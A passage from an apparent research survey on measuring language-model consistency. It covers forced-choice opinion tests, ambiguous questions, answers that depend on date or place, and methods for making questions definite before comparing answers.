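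That answers the objection for the models they tested, but they left out models that seemed unable to answer multiple-choice questions, including most of the smaller ones. Their open-ended test also forced an answer at a later stage. The model wrote a paragraph of arguments, and a second model usually had to decide whether the paragraph leaned towards supporting or opposing the topic, even if the arguments were balanced. But allowing models to abstain changed their consistency only slightly.

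The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Röttger and colleagues found that models often took no side unless forced, and that two models from 2023 gave unstable answers when forced. Moore and colleagues found that larger models usually kept to the same side when the format made them choose. A model could decline to give an opinion in ordinary use but lean the same way whenever it has to choose. Steady forced answers are therefore good evidence of a stable leaning, but not that the model would assert that view if it were free to decline.

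Forcing a choice also has practical uses. *Mind the Gap* excludes "equal preference" and "depends" when ranking a model's values, because too many ties would make the ranking impossible, but warns that forced comparisons often hide indifference or doubt. A ranking can help predict what a model will do when it must choose, but it doesn't show that the model's preferences are strong.

Some ways of forcing an answer leave no record of the model's first reply. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated each survey question until they had 50 valid answers, so a model that declined nine times out of ten would look the same as one that always answered. They dropped GPT-4 because valid answers were so hard to obtain. Survey researchers face a similar choice with human respondents. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) notes that open-ended questions can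 increase "don't know" replies and refusals but often measure knowledge more accurately.

### Newer models

By 2026, leading models answered survey questions much more readily. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put each of a set of European Social Survey questions to ten model configurations 20 times. The prompt asked for a number on a scale but didn't insist on one. Refusal rates ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, with GPT-5.5 at 4.6%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 2024 results, because the questions differ and many are about personal values instead of politics.

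Refusals still varied between identical prompts. Mistral Medium 3.5, set to high reasoning effort, refused 11.2% of the time but answered every question at least once. Claude Opus 4.7 never answered five of the 53 questions. Those five account for 100 of its roughly 220 refusals, so more than half of its refusals were on questions it answered on other attempts. If a tester had asked each question only once, whether they recorded a refusal or an answer would have depended partly on chance.

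The answers varied too. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same number all 20 times on 40 of the 52 questions it answered, whereas DeepSeek V4 did so on only 8 of 53. Wightman and colleagues conclude that Moore and colleagues' finding of consistency may not hold for the DeepSeek models or Mistral Medium 3.5. But their test is stricter in one respect, because it counts a move of a single point along a scale as a change. It also used each model's default settings, which usually allow some randomness, while Moore and colleagues set the randomness to zero.

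Researchers still disagree about how forcing a model to choose from fixed options affects its answers. *GYROval* (2026) reviews studies in which removing the fixed options strengthened a model's apparent cultural leanings, and others in which the results stayed fairly similar. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) summarises several tests of political and value questions in which larger models were more robust to rewording, though none was completely robust. Neither review settles whether the newest models would keep the same opinions if they were free to decline. Testing this would require asking the same models the same questions with and without forced choice, several times each, and recording every refusal.

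## When do two different answers to an ambiguous question not conflict?

To keep "Tbilisi" and "Atlanta" from counting as a contradiction, a tester can treat a question as a set of readings, each with its own right answer:

"What is the capital of Georgia?" = {(the country, Tbilisi), (the US state, Atlanta)}

Two answers to an ambiguous question contradict each other only if they address the same reading of the question and cannot both be true under it. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could be about the country or the US state. "Tbilisi" and "Batumi" contradict each other if both are about the country. If a model answers "Tbilisi" for the country and "Savannah" for the state, the second answer is wrong but doesn't conflict with the first.

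Some ambiguous questions have the same answer under every reading. For example, the answer to "Is the capital of Georgia south of Berlin?" is "yes" whether Georgia means the country or the US state. If a model answers both "yes" and "no" to this question, the ambiguity doesn't explain the difference, and at least one answer is wrong.

### Where the different answers come from

| Source | Question | Answers that can both be right |
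|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous name | "What does Billy Preston play?" | "Piano" (the musician) and "basketball" (the athlete) |
| Ambiguous grammar | "What is half of six plus two?" | "Five" (half of six, then add two) and "four" (half of the total) |
| Vague standard | "Is Mont Blanc a high mountain?" | "Yes" (for Europe) and "no" (for the Himalayas) |
| Several right answers | "Where is the Colosseum?" | "Rome" and "Italy" |

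Missing dates and places have a similar effect, but they need separate treatment because the right answer can change over time.

"Where is the Colosseum?" has only one reading, even though "Rome" and "Italy" are both valid answers. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, therefore call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single interpretation. They test whether one response could include both answers without making either incorrect, irrelevant or misleading. "The Colosseum is in Rome, Italy" passes, but "The capital of Georgia is Tbilisi and Atlanta" does not. Two items from the same list, such as two places where a film crew worked, also pass unless one answer is presented as the complete list. For example, if the question is which countries border Greece, "only Albania" conflicts with "Bulgaria".

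Vague standards are harder to handle because nobody can list every place where the line might be drawn. Two speakers can also use different standards for what looks like the same phrase. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a survey about a person who has never skied but has studied textbooks and videos. Among Japanese speakers, 68% judged that this person knows how to ski, compared with 19% of English speakers. The pattern reversed for someone who gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without training, with 79% of English speakers and 17% of Japanese speakers judging that the person knows how to sing well.

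Mizumoto and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in what the phrases mean in the two languages. A cultural explanation would need two large effects in opposite directions, and they know of no such effects. If they are right, a model could answer the ski question "no" in English and "yes" in Japanese and be correct both times, even when the translation is accurate.

### How common ambiguity is

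Annotators for AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset, looked for every plausible answer to questions that people had typed into a search engine. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that over half of these questions were ambiguous, compared with about 16% in TriviaQA, a set of questions by trivia enthusiasts. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a language model to classify the questions in several popular test sets and found that 16% to over 50% were underspecified. Models did worse on those questions, and their accuracy rose when the researchers rewrote the questions to be fully specified but kept the same expected answers.

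The AmbigQA count depends on a broad definition of ambiguity. Lee and colleagues applied a stricter test by hand to 1,679 of the dataset's questions, after removing those whose answers change over time. They overturned 206 "ambiguous" labels, about a third of the 605 implied by their figures, and found 15 ambiguous questions that the original annotators had missed. One of the overturned labels was for a question asking where the oldest bristlecone pine is. The annotators had listed a peak, a state and a country, all of which describe the same place.

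The questions that remain ambiguous can still distort a score badly. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that 575 ambiguous AmbigQA questions split into 2,460 specific ones, or about 4.3 each. Suppose a question has four readings with four different answers, and a model can answer each reading correctly but responds to one at random each time. Two of its answers will match a quarter of the time, so its expected consistency score is 0.25 even though every answer is correct under one of the readings.

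### Can a tester excuse any contradiction by inventing a reading?

If a model says that *Seinfeld* premiered on NBC and later that it premiered on ABC, someone could argue that the second answer referred to another programme with the same name. Vague words make such excuses even easier, because someone can always claim that the model applied a slightly different standard in each answer. A tester who accepted every such excuse would never find a contradiction, so the score would not measure consistency.

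A reading should count only if there is evidence for it other than the conflict it would excuse. The best evidence is a list of readings that the tester fixes before seeing any replies. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) takes this approach with underspecified financial questions, calculating a reference answer for each reading. For example, if a question asks for a company's profit without specifying before or after tax, the tester would have both figures ready, and a reply that matches neither is wrong. The paper also scores the basis that an answer states. A stated basis, such as "the state capital" in "Atlanta, the state capital", is direct evidence of the reading behind the answer.

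The prompt can also provide evidence of which reading the user intended. If the user has just been discussing the Caucasus, a question about Georgia is about the country. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) instead fixes the intended reading by giving a simulated user one specific intent and hiding it from the model. This establishes whether an answer served the user, but not whether two answers conflict, because a model that guesses the wrong intent may still give a true answer to another reading.

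Agreement among people is another way to check whether a reading is real. Two researchers in Lee's group independently sorted 150 questions into four classes, two ambiguous and two unambiguous, and agreed on 88% of them (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Since both had helped devise the definition, their agreement shows that people can apply the definition consistently, but not that ordinary users would see the same readings. For vague standards, surveys of speakers are better evidence. The ski survey gives a reason to accept different answers in English and Japanese that doesn't depend on any model's output.

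Some answers show which reading of an ambiguous question the model used. If the question is "What is the capital of Georgia?", the answer "Atlanta" makes little sense unless the model meant the US state. A yes-or-no answer reveals less. If the question is whether the capital of Georgia has more than a million inhabitants, the right answer is "yes" for Tbilisi and "no" for Atlanta, so even random answers would each be correct under one reading. For yes-or-no questions, a tester should ask the model to state its reading or answer a follow-up question before accepting that the reading changed.

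A model's later explanation of what it meant is weak evidence of how it read the question, because the model may have invented that reading afterwards. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter check. It requires a clarified question to have exactly one answer, which must also be a right answer to the original question. Its example is "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?", where the right answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" fails the check because its one answer doesn't answer the question about the snake.

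Their method, CircleClar, works as follows:

1. The model lists all plausible answers to the original question, several times.
2. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question that the answer would fit.
3. The model answers each clarified question afresh, several times.
4. The method keeps an answer only if the model reliably returns to it.

In the *Seinfeld* case, the model would have to write a question to which "ABC" is the answer. If it wrote "Which network first aired the sitcom starring Jerry Seinfeld?" and then answered "NBC", the method would discard "ABC". Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may repeat the same factual error every time, so an answer can pass the check and still be wrong. The check therefore works best alongside a list of readings from another source.

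Testers can also make the opposite mistake and treat harmless variety as conflict. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* includes a simple method that inferred ambiguity from the number of different answers a model gave. The method recognised none of the unambiguous questions because it counted paraphrases as separate answers. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) guards against this by telling its language-model judge to group compatible replies and to split a group only for a concrete reason. Testers should need an equally concrete reason to excuse a conflict.

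### Do models choose the right reading?

Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six models on 49 names that can refer to a company or to something else, such as Apple, Amazon and Boeing. They confirmed that the models could describe both meanings of every name. They then asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as the founding year of Apple, and checked whether the reply was about that meaning, but not whether the year was correct.

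The models chose the right reading in 80.0% of plain prompts. When the prompt included a hint, as in "the founding year of company Apple", this rose to 90.5%.

When the models made errors, they tended to choose the better-known meaning. To find each model's preferred reading, the researchers asked it to group the names by what they had in common, without suggesting a category.

| Reading the prompt called for | Plain prompt | With a hint |
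|---|---|---|
| The one the model preferred | 85.4% | 99.0% |
| The other one | 74.5% | 85.1% |

One model, when asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", replied that Boeing was a corporation. The models did better with Tesla and Disney, where the person's Wikipedia page is more popular than the company's. These models are now old, and the strongest already did better than average. GPT-4o chose the right reading in 88.8% of plain prompts.

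One of the study's preliminary tests suggests that asking a model whether a question is ambiguous may be unreliable. All six models could describe both meanings of a name when asked about each one, but only Llama 3 recognised that every name could mean something else.

The study also found answers that contradict each other under any reading of the question. The researchers turned the models' own answers into yes-or-no questions and asked the models to confirm them. GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on 5 December 1901, then gave that as his date of birth. Both answers are about the same man and the same event.

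### When two correct answers follow different rules

Number sequences allow a cleaner test because a tester can list every rule that fits. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) uses the sequence 7, 11, 15. If each number is four more than the last, the next is 19. But the sequence also fits a rule that multiplies a counter by three and sets the last two binary digits of the result to 1. For counter values of 2, 3, 4 and 5, this rule gives 7, 11, 15 and 15, so the next number is 15.

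The researchers used one prompt to ask for the next number in a sequence and another to ask for the rule. They counted the two answers as consistent only if the model's rule produced the whole sequence, including the next number the model had given. Average consistency ranged from 67% for text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, to 82% for GPT-4. If the models had chosen each valid answer independently, average consistency would have been about 9% to 15%.

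The model could choose steadily and still leave room for the alternatives. Text-davinci-003 almost always gave the other correct continuations higher probabilities than the incorrect ones. The test always used the model's most probable answer. With the random sampling that chatbots normally use, some of the other correct continuations would probably have appeared.

Suppose a model gives 19 as the next number and the binary rule as the explanation. Each answer is correct by itself, so whether they conflict depends on the prompts. They don't conflict if the model was asked for a number that *could* come next and a rule that *could* fit. They do conflict if it was asked which rule actually generated the sequence and which number that rule gives next, because the binary rule gives 15. That question has only one meaning, but it is hard to answer because three numbers are too few to identify the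 rule.

In the main experiment, Bartsch and colleagues asked the models for "the next number" and "the code that generates the above sequence", which seems closer to the stricter version. They also tried telling the models to choose at random whenever several answers fitted. That instruction makes a mismatch acceptable, but it had little effect on how often the answers matched.

### Is switching readings a failure?

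Bartsch and colleagues count a switch between rules as inconsistency, and Sedova and colleagues also treat the choice of reading as a matter of self-consistency. The best argument for this view is that if a model gives a number according to one rule and then explains it with another, the explanation is false. A silent switch can also mislead a user, who cannot know that the second answer was for a different reading of the question.

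Under Lee's definition, the disagreement comes from the question. A model that names Tbilisi as the capital of Georgia today and Atlanta tomorrow has asserted nothing false and may have stable beliefs about both cities. Mizumoto and colleagues describe a case in which a test that demands the same answer in English and Japanese would penalise a model for using each language as its speakers do. But a model that follows each language's usage will give a bilingual user opposite answers, and the researchers leave open which norm should take priority.

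Testers can resolve much of this dispute by counting contradictions and changes of reading separately. Suppose a model gives 20 pairs of answers. In 14 pairs the answers agree, in four they address different readings from a list fixed in advance, and in two they contradict each other. The ordinary formula gives a score of 70%. Testers would convey more by reporting that 10% of pairs were contradictions and 20% were changes of reading.

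Whether a change of reading is a fault then depends on what had settled the reading:

- If the wording settles it, as a request for a founding year does, the model has misunderstood the question.
- If an earlier message in the same conversation settles it, the model has lost track of the subject.
- If nothing settles it and the model answers in separate conversations, the change is unhelpful but not an error.

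### Agreement does not prove that a question is clear

In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested whether ambiguous programming tasks can be found by asking a model the same question several times and checking whether its answers vary. They used versions of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, that other researchers had rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote ten programs for each task, and the researchers compared how the programs behaved on the same inputs.

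Depending on the model and the type of rewriting, all ten programs behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the underspecified tasks. They also behaved identically on some of the original tasks. One was to find the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number.

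Ten identical samples can miss a different interpretation. If a model had a 26% chance of choosing one each time, ten samples would miss it about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 25 samples, the share of tasks with identical programs fell to between 23.8% and 61.6%. More sampling therefore uncovers some alternatives, but for many tasks none appears.

Agreement is harmless when the programs do what the user wanted. But on 23% to 55% of the underspecified tasks, all ten programs agreed and were wrong, compared with roughly 10% of the original tasks. The programs alone give no way to tell the harmless cases from the harmful ones. Systems that ask the user for clarification only when their samples differ therefore miss the harmful cases. In a simulation with GPT-4.1-mini, such a system gave a wrong program without asking for clarification on 11% to 49.7% of tasks, depending on the task set.

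Underspecification increased variation on average, by a factor of 2.79 for Claude. Disagreement is therefore some evidence that a question is unclear, but agreement is a poor sign of clarity. The effect may be larger or smaller in ordinary use because the gaps in the rewritten tasks were artificial.

### Readings that a model cannot produce

A model may also stick to one reading because it doesn't know the answer to any other. Tang and colleagues distinguish *world ambiguity*, the number of right answers a question has across its readings, from *model ambiguity*, the number of those answers that a particular model knows and can give. If *W* is the set of right answers and *P* is the set of answers that the model gives with more than negligible probability, then:

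world ambiguity = |*W*|

model ambiguity = |*W* ∩ *P*|

The *Jungle Book* question has a world ambiguity of at least two. A model that knows only the cast of the 2016 film has a model ambiguity of one, so it will answer "Scarlett Johansson" every time and get a consistency score of 1.0. A model that knows both casts and picks each film half the time has a lower expected score, 0.5, even though it knows more.

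On AmbigQA, larger models could generally produce more of a question's correct answers, though even the strongest fell well short of the full set. Consistency on ambiguous questions could therefore fall as models learn more, although the most capable model in Bartsch's study was also the most consistent.

Tang and colleagues suggest that a model should abstain if it can produce no right answer, answer if it can produce one, and ask for clarification if it can produce several. The second case is doubtful because the question may have other readings that the model cannot answer. If a user asks who starred in a film and means the 1967 one, a model that knows only the cast of a later film with the same title would name the wrong actor without warning. The definition ignores the 1967 reading even though the model might know that the earlier film exists.

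Lee and colleagues object to definitions of ambiguity that depend on a particular model, because whether a question counts as ambiguous can then change with each new model. That objection seems right for scoring contradictions. Whether two answers can both be true does not depend on which model gave them, so the tester should use the full list of the question's readings.

A tester can check whether a change of reading explains two different answers by asking about each reading separately. Suppose a model answers "Holloway" once and "Johansson" once to a question that could refer to either the 1967 or the 2016 film. If it names the right actor when asked about each film, it plausibly read the original question in two ways. If it answers "Johansson" for both, it doesn't reliably connect Holloway with the earlier film, and the tester has little reason to attribute the original difference to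 ambiguity.

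## What if the right answer depends on the date or the place?

The right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" depends on the country and the date. In Britain it was "Keir Starmer" until 20 July 2026, when Andy Burnham succeeded him (Lawless, 2026, *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*). If a model answers "Starmer" on one run and "Burnham" on another, each answer may be right for a different date.

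A tester can check this by attaching a place and a date to each answer:

(United Kingdom, June 2026, Keir Starmer)

(United Kingdom, August 2026, Andy Burnham)

Both claims are true. Answering "Burnham" for June 2026 would contradict the first. For 20 July, the date alone doesn't settle the answer, because each man was prime minister for part of the day. Related answers can also change on different days. Burnham became leader of the governing Labour Party on 17 July, so for one weekend the party leader and the prime minister were different people.

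### How many questions depend on date or place

In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) call a question time-dependent if at least two dates give it different right answers, and place-dependent if at least two places do. They distinguish this dependence from ordinary ambiguity because people rarely notice it. Most readers assume a question is about here and now.

The researchers took English questions from four existing collections and asked annotators whether the answers depended on time. In NQ-Open, a set of real search-engine questions, about 16.5% had answers that did. The share varied by source, from 11% for questions answered by a paragraph of Wikipedia to 42% for questions answered by a table. Annotators then wrote a short timeline for each time-dependent question, with the current answer, the previous one and the dates of each. Many of the previous answers lasted only about a year.

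Place-dependent questions were scarce because the people who built the original collections had often rejected them as ambiguous. Zhang and Choi made their own by deleting place names from questions, as in "When was the last time states were created?" (1959 for the United States, 1996 for Nigeria). Between 37% and 46% of the edited questions depended on place, but that is weak evidence of how often real users leave a place out.

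FreshQA, which Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FreshLLMs*, has 600 questions in four equal groups: questions whose answers never change, questions whose answers change over several years, questions whose answers change within a year or less, and questions with false premises. The researchers chose the equal split, so it doesn't indicate how common each type is in practice. They left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week and promised to keep the answer key up to date.

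Answer keys become outdated. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) took questions with fast-changing answers from FreshQA and two other sets. They traced 86% of the annotation errors they found to changes since the key was written.

### Four dates that can differ

Two runs can give different answers because any of four dates has changed:

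| Date | Run that gives "Starmer" | Run that gives "Burnham" |
|---|---|---|
| Date asked about | The question says "in June 2026" | The question says "in August 2026" |
| Date of the training evidence | The model draws on text from 2025 | The model draws on text from autumn 2026 |
| Date the model takes to be today | The prompt gives 1 July 2026 as today | The prompt gives 1 December 2026 as today |
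| Date of a retrieved page | The search finds a 2025 profile of Starmer | The search finds a report of the handover |

*The date asked about.* People usually set a date once in a conversation and then leave it out. Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models*, built 1.47 million short question chains to test whether models keep to that date. One chain asks who was the UK prime minister in 2012, then who was the deputy prime minister "at that time". Even with the correct earlier answers in the conversation, GPT-4 gave the present-day answer in about 16% of the cases where the present-day and historical answers differed. This rose to 29% when GPT-4 was given each question alone, but that is weaker evidence of a fault because a follow-up question on its own often doesn't indicate the past. GPT-4 is also an old model.

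Providers report a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends. The latest cutoff reported for the models *BlindToChange* (2026) tested was January 2026, so none of them should have learned of Burnham's appointment in training. But reported cutoffs are approximate. *DeclineCraft* (2026) warns that they can differ from the dates a model's knowledge actually covers, and Vu and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had been exposed to text from after their reported cutoffs.

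A single model also holds evidence from many dates. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied changes of office holder, such as a new chief executive, in four small open models. They looked for cases that met two conditions:

P(older name | question) > P(newer name | question)

P(newer name | question with date) ≫ P(older name | question with date)

Here the model can produce the newer name but gives the older one until the question includes a date. This happened in 4% to 10% of the changes for which the model could produce the newer name. Adding a one-line date prefix got the model to give the newer name in 61% to 81% of these cases.

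A model can only infer the date from its training or its prompt. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to measure which year models treat as current. It asked them directly, and it had them continue phrases such as "In 2025 there", where "was" implies that 2025 is past and "will" implies that it isn't.

Asking a model what year it is doesn't show which year its other answers assume. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model to use a year given in its system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. The model stated the given year correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its verb tenses matched for only 1.7%. Qwen3.5-27B, a larger and newer model, stated the right year every time, and its tenses matched for 53%.

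Testers may not know what date a model has received. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) used GPT-5.5 through a reseller and found that it gave the current date in all seven checks, although their prompts hadn't supplied it.

Hu and colleagues found that leading models with web search often made mistakes after finding the evidence they needed, because conflicting pages misled them. Choosing the newest page doesn't always help, because it may concern another country or be an old claim republished under a new date.

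*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) summarises work by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that outdated documents can cause a model to change a correct answer. Telling the models when the old evidence stopped applying helped the larger ones.

Giving a system updated documents doesn't fully override what it learned in training. Zhang and Choi gave a search-based system an updated copy of Wikipedia, and it correctly answered 26.6% of questions whose answers had stayed the same since its training data was collected, but only 11.5% of questions whose answers had changed.

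### When the contradiction is real

A pair of answers shows that a model contradicts itself if four conditions hold:

- the same model gave both answers
- both answers concern the same stated date and place
- the model had the same evidence each time
- the answers cannot both be true

The answers "Starmer" and "Burnham" can't both be right for 1 August 2026, whatever the model has read. But if the two runs retrieved different pages, the conflict more likely comes from the pages and is weak evidence of what the model believes. If neither the question nor the prompt gives a date, the tester should ask again with one before counting a contradiction.

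Phan and Nguyen's study shows how much stating a date can change models' answers. Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 in July 2025, and the researchers asked 67 models which province various old addresses belong to. When the question mentioned the reform, 20 models gave the new province at least half the time. When it mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Adding "as of" and a recent month raised that figure to 100% for six of the 20. A tester who compared answers to the dated and undated questions would find many conflicts, but the undated question doesn't specify which period it refers to.

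The researchers also added a sentence giving a recent date ("today is ...") to either the system prompt or the question. With the date in the system prompt and reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still named only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. Moving the sentence into the question lowered that share by 14 to 76 percentage points for six of the eight models tested both ways. Both prompts state the same date, so these differences are much closer to real contradictions.

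A model that gives the old province for an abolished district may be answering correctly, because the question could be about the old map. Phan and Nguyen checked this by using new ward names instead. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then mostly gave the new province first, which fits this explanation. DeepSeek still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform, so the explanation doesn't fit its answers.

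Some answers changed even when the prompt stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 80 of the undated questions three times each, and its three answers got the same label on only 56% of them. The labels were "new province", "old province", "both" and "neither", so some of the changes may be between naming one province and naming both.

An answer that names both provinces can be consistent. "It was in Bình Dương and is now in Ho Chi Minh City" makes two compatible claims about different dates. With reasoning on and the date in its system prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 named both provinces, with the old one first, 96% of the time. A scorer that recorded only the first name would have marked those answers as outdated. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) counts an answer that cites both the old and new versions of a law as wrong. That makes sense when only one version governs the case, but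 a consistency test should first check whether the answer assigns each version to the right period.

Consistent answers can be wrong when the right answer changes over time. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested which version of a medical guideline models favoured for each year from 2000 to 2026. In some cases a model favoured the latest version for every year. Those answers would get a perfect score on an ordinary consistency measure, even though they should have changed when the guideline did. For a guideline that changed once, a better test would require one switch at the right year and count extra switches between neighbouring years as inconsistent.

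Answers should also agree when two questions refer to the same date in different ways, such as "in August 2026" and "in the month after Starmer left office". *Temporal Referential Consistency* (2025) tested models on this in several languages and found that they did poorly.

Stating a date can itself cause errors. It made Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 wrongly place some Vietnamese wards in a neighbouring province even though their province hadn't changed, lowering accuracy on those wards by 18 to 21 points. Zhang and Choi saw a similar effect in 2021, when adding a date to questions with unchanging answers cut one model's accuracy from 27.2% to 19.5%. Testers should therefore include some questions whose answers stayed the same, to see how much of any difference comes from the added words.

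### How to score "as of my last update"

Suppose a tester asks who the British prime minister is in December 2026, and compares each reply with "Andy Burnham":

| Reply | Best treated as | Conflict with "Andy Burnham"? |
|---|---|---|
| "As of my last update, it was Keir Starmer." | Dated answer | No, because it concerns an earlier date |
| "It's probably Keir Starmer, but my information may be old." | Hedge | Yes, though the claim is weaker |
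| "I don't have access to current information." | Abstention | No, because it names nobody |
| "Keir Starmer." | Plain answer | Yes, if the prompt stated the date |

Kirichenko and colleagues' benchmark would credit the first reply as a suitable abstention, because its judge is told to count an approximate answer with a disclaimer about the model's cutoff as an abstention. Vu and colleagues' stricter scoring would mark it wrong, because it accepts such a reply only if the fact clearly hasn't changed since the cutoff. Neither rule establishes whether two replies conflict.

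The dated reading seems best for consistency because it keeps what the model asserted. The reply commits the model to Starmer at an earlier date and to nobody in December 2026. A scorer should therefore count it as a non-answer to the question about the present, but still be able to compare it with other claims about the earlier date. For example, "As of January 2026, it was Burnham" would contradict "As of January 2026, it was Starmer".

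A reply that begins "As of my last update" often doesn't give the date of that update. The tester can ask the model for the date or record it as unknown, but shouldn't fill in the provider's reported cutoff without noting it. The disclaimer makes no difference if the fact cannot change. "As of my last update, *Seinfeld* premiered on ABC" is an ordinary answer that contradicts "NBC".

These choices can affect a large share of replies. In Vu and colleagues' 2023 tests, GPT-4 declined to answer 60% of the questions with fast-changing answers, and ChatGPT declined 16%.

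### Jurisdictions and units

When a question omits the place, a model may assume one without saying so. Zhang and Choi tested a search-based system without giving it a location. Its answers matched the right answer for the United States on 23.8% of questions, for India on 10%, and for rarely mentioned places on 2.9%. They conclude that models tend to assume an American or Indian user, although the first two figures come from only 42 and 20 questions.

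Legal questions often need both a place and a date. The minimum age for buying alcohol is 18 in Britain and 21 in the United States, so either number can be right. The relevant date may be earlier than the day someone asks. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) dates the facts of each legal case, because the right answer depends on which version of the law applied then.

Missing units are easier to handle, as when a question asks for the boiling point of water without specifying Celsius or Fahrenheit. Once the tester knows which unit each answer uses, they can convert one figure and compare the two, allowing for rounding.

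## How can a question be made definite before its answers are compared?

A tester can convert units after collecting the answers, but most gaps in a question take more work. Take "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?", where the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Suppose a model answers this question ten times, naming Johansson six times and Holloway four times. Only 21 of the 45 pairs match, so the consistency score is 0.47. The model may be confusing the two casts, or it may know both and take the question to be about a different film each time. Testers have five ways to deal with this:

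| Protocol | What the tester does with the snake question | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Leaves the question out | Someone must read every question, and the test shrinks |
| Write in the detail | Adds "in the 1967 film" | Each rewrite needs checking |
| List the readings | Asks about the 1967 and 2016 films separately | Several questions replace one |
| Let the model ask | Answers "Which film?" from a fixed script | Each question needs a script and an extra turn |
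| Sort the replies | Has a judge record which film each reply is about | Each reply needs a judgement |

### Removing unclear questions

The simplest approach is to delete questions that are too vague, as Moore and colleagues did for ValueConsistency, their set of questions about values. Two of them read the questions in English and made the deletions. They dropped the whole topic of education reform, for example, because its questions ranged from whether American education needs reform to whether standardized tests measure students' abilities.

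Rewordings need their own check because they can change a question's meaning. For example, "Which actress voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" rules out Holloway. Moore and colleagues reviewed all the English paraphrases, which GPT-4 had written. They removed three of 657 on controversial topics for changing the meaning, and none of 396 on uncontroversial ones. The changes they found were subtle. One version asked whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and another asked whether doing so was the government's responsibility. Someone could favour the policy without thinking the government has a duty to adopt it.

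With five wordings per question, one bad paraphrase affects four of the ten pairs. Three bad paraphrases would have affected at most 12 of roughly 1,300 pairs, or 0.9%, so changes of meaning can't explain much of the inconsistency in the English results. The evidence for the other languages is weaker, because the researchers report only that annotators rated the paraphrases as equivalent significantly more often than chance.

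Checking thousands of questions by hand is slow, so testers may want to use a model to find the unclear ones. Huang and colleagues used one to find underspecified questions in popular test sets, after comparing ten models on questions that people had already labelled. The best, Qwen3-4B, correctly classified 71% of 855 questions and 77% of a smaller set that an expert had checked. It did better than the 32-billion-parameter version of the same model.

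That accuracy is too low for unsupervised cleaning. Suppose 300 of 1,000 questions are underspecified and the classifier correctly labels 77% of each kind. It would remove 231 underspecified questions and 161 clear ones, and 69 of the 608 that remained (11%) would still be underspecified.

Other tests of detection give similar or worse results. Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, tested models on pairs of sentences such as "Don't spend too much" and "Don't spend too much cash". The best model, Mistral 7B, identified the less specific sentence 74% of the time, where chance is 50%. Shi, Castellucci and colleagues, in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, say that earlier attempts to detect ambiguity by prompting were largely equivalent to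 random guessing.

Newer models do somewhat better. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate the ambiguity of each AmbigQA question. Given a random ambiguous question and a random clear one, the models rated the ambiguous one higher 58% to 67% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest. A model's internal activity may indicate ambiguity better than its replies do. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* reports that measures based on a small Llama model's outputs scored about 54% on the same kind of comparison, while classifiers using its internal activity scored 71% to 73%. On TriviaQA, the internal activity gave no advantage. Some of the apparent errors in these AmbigQA results may come from mislabeled questions, since Lee and colleagues overturned about a third of the "ambiguous" labels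 they checked.

Even a perfect filter would change what the test measures. People ask about *The Jungle Book* without specifying the film, and a test with only clear questions can't measure how a model handles that. A tester who removes unclear questions can keep them as a separate set, so that the consistency score on clear questions isn't mistaken for a score on ordinary use.

### Writing in the missing detail

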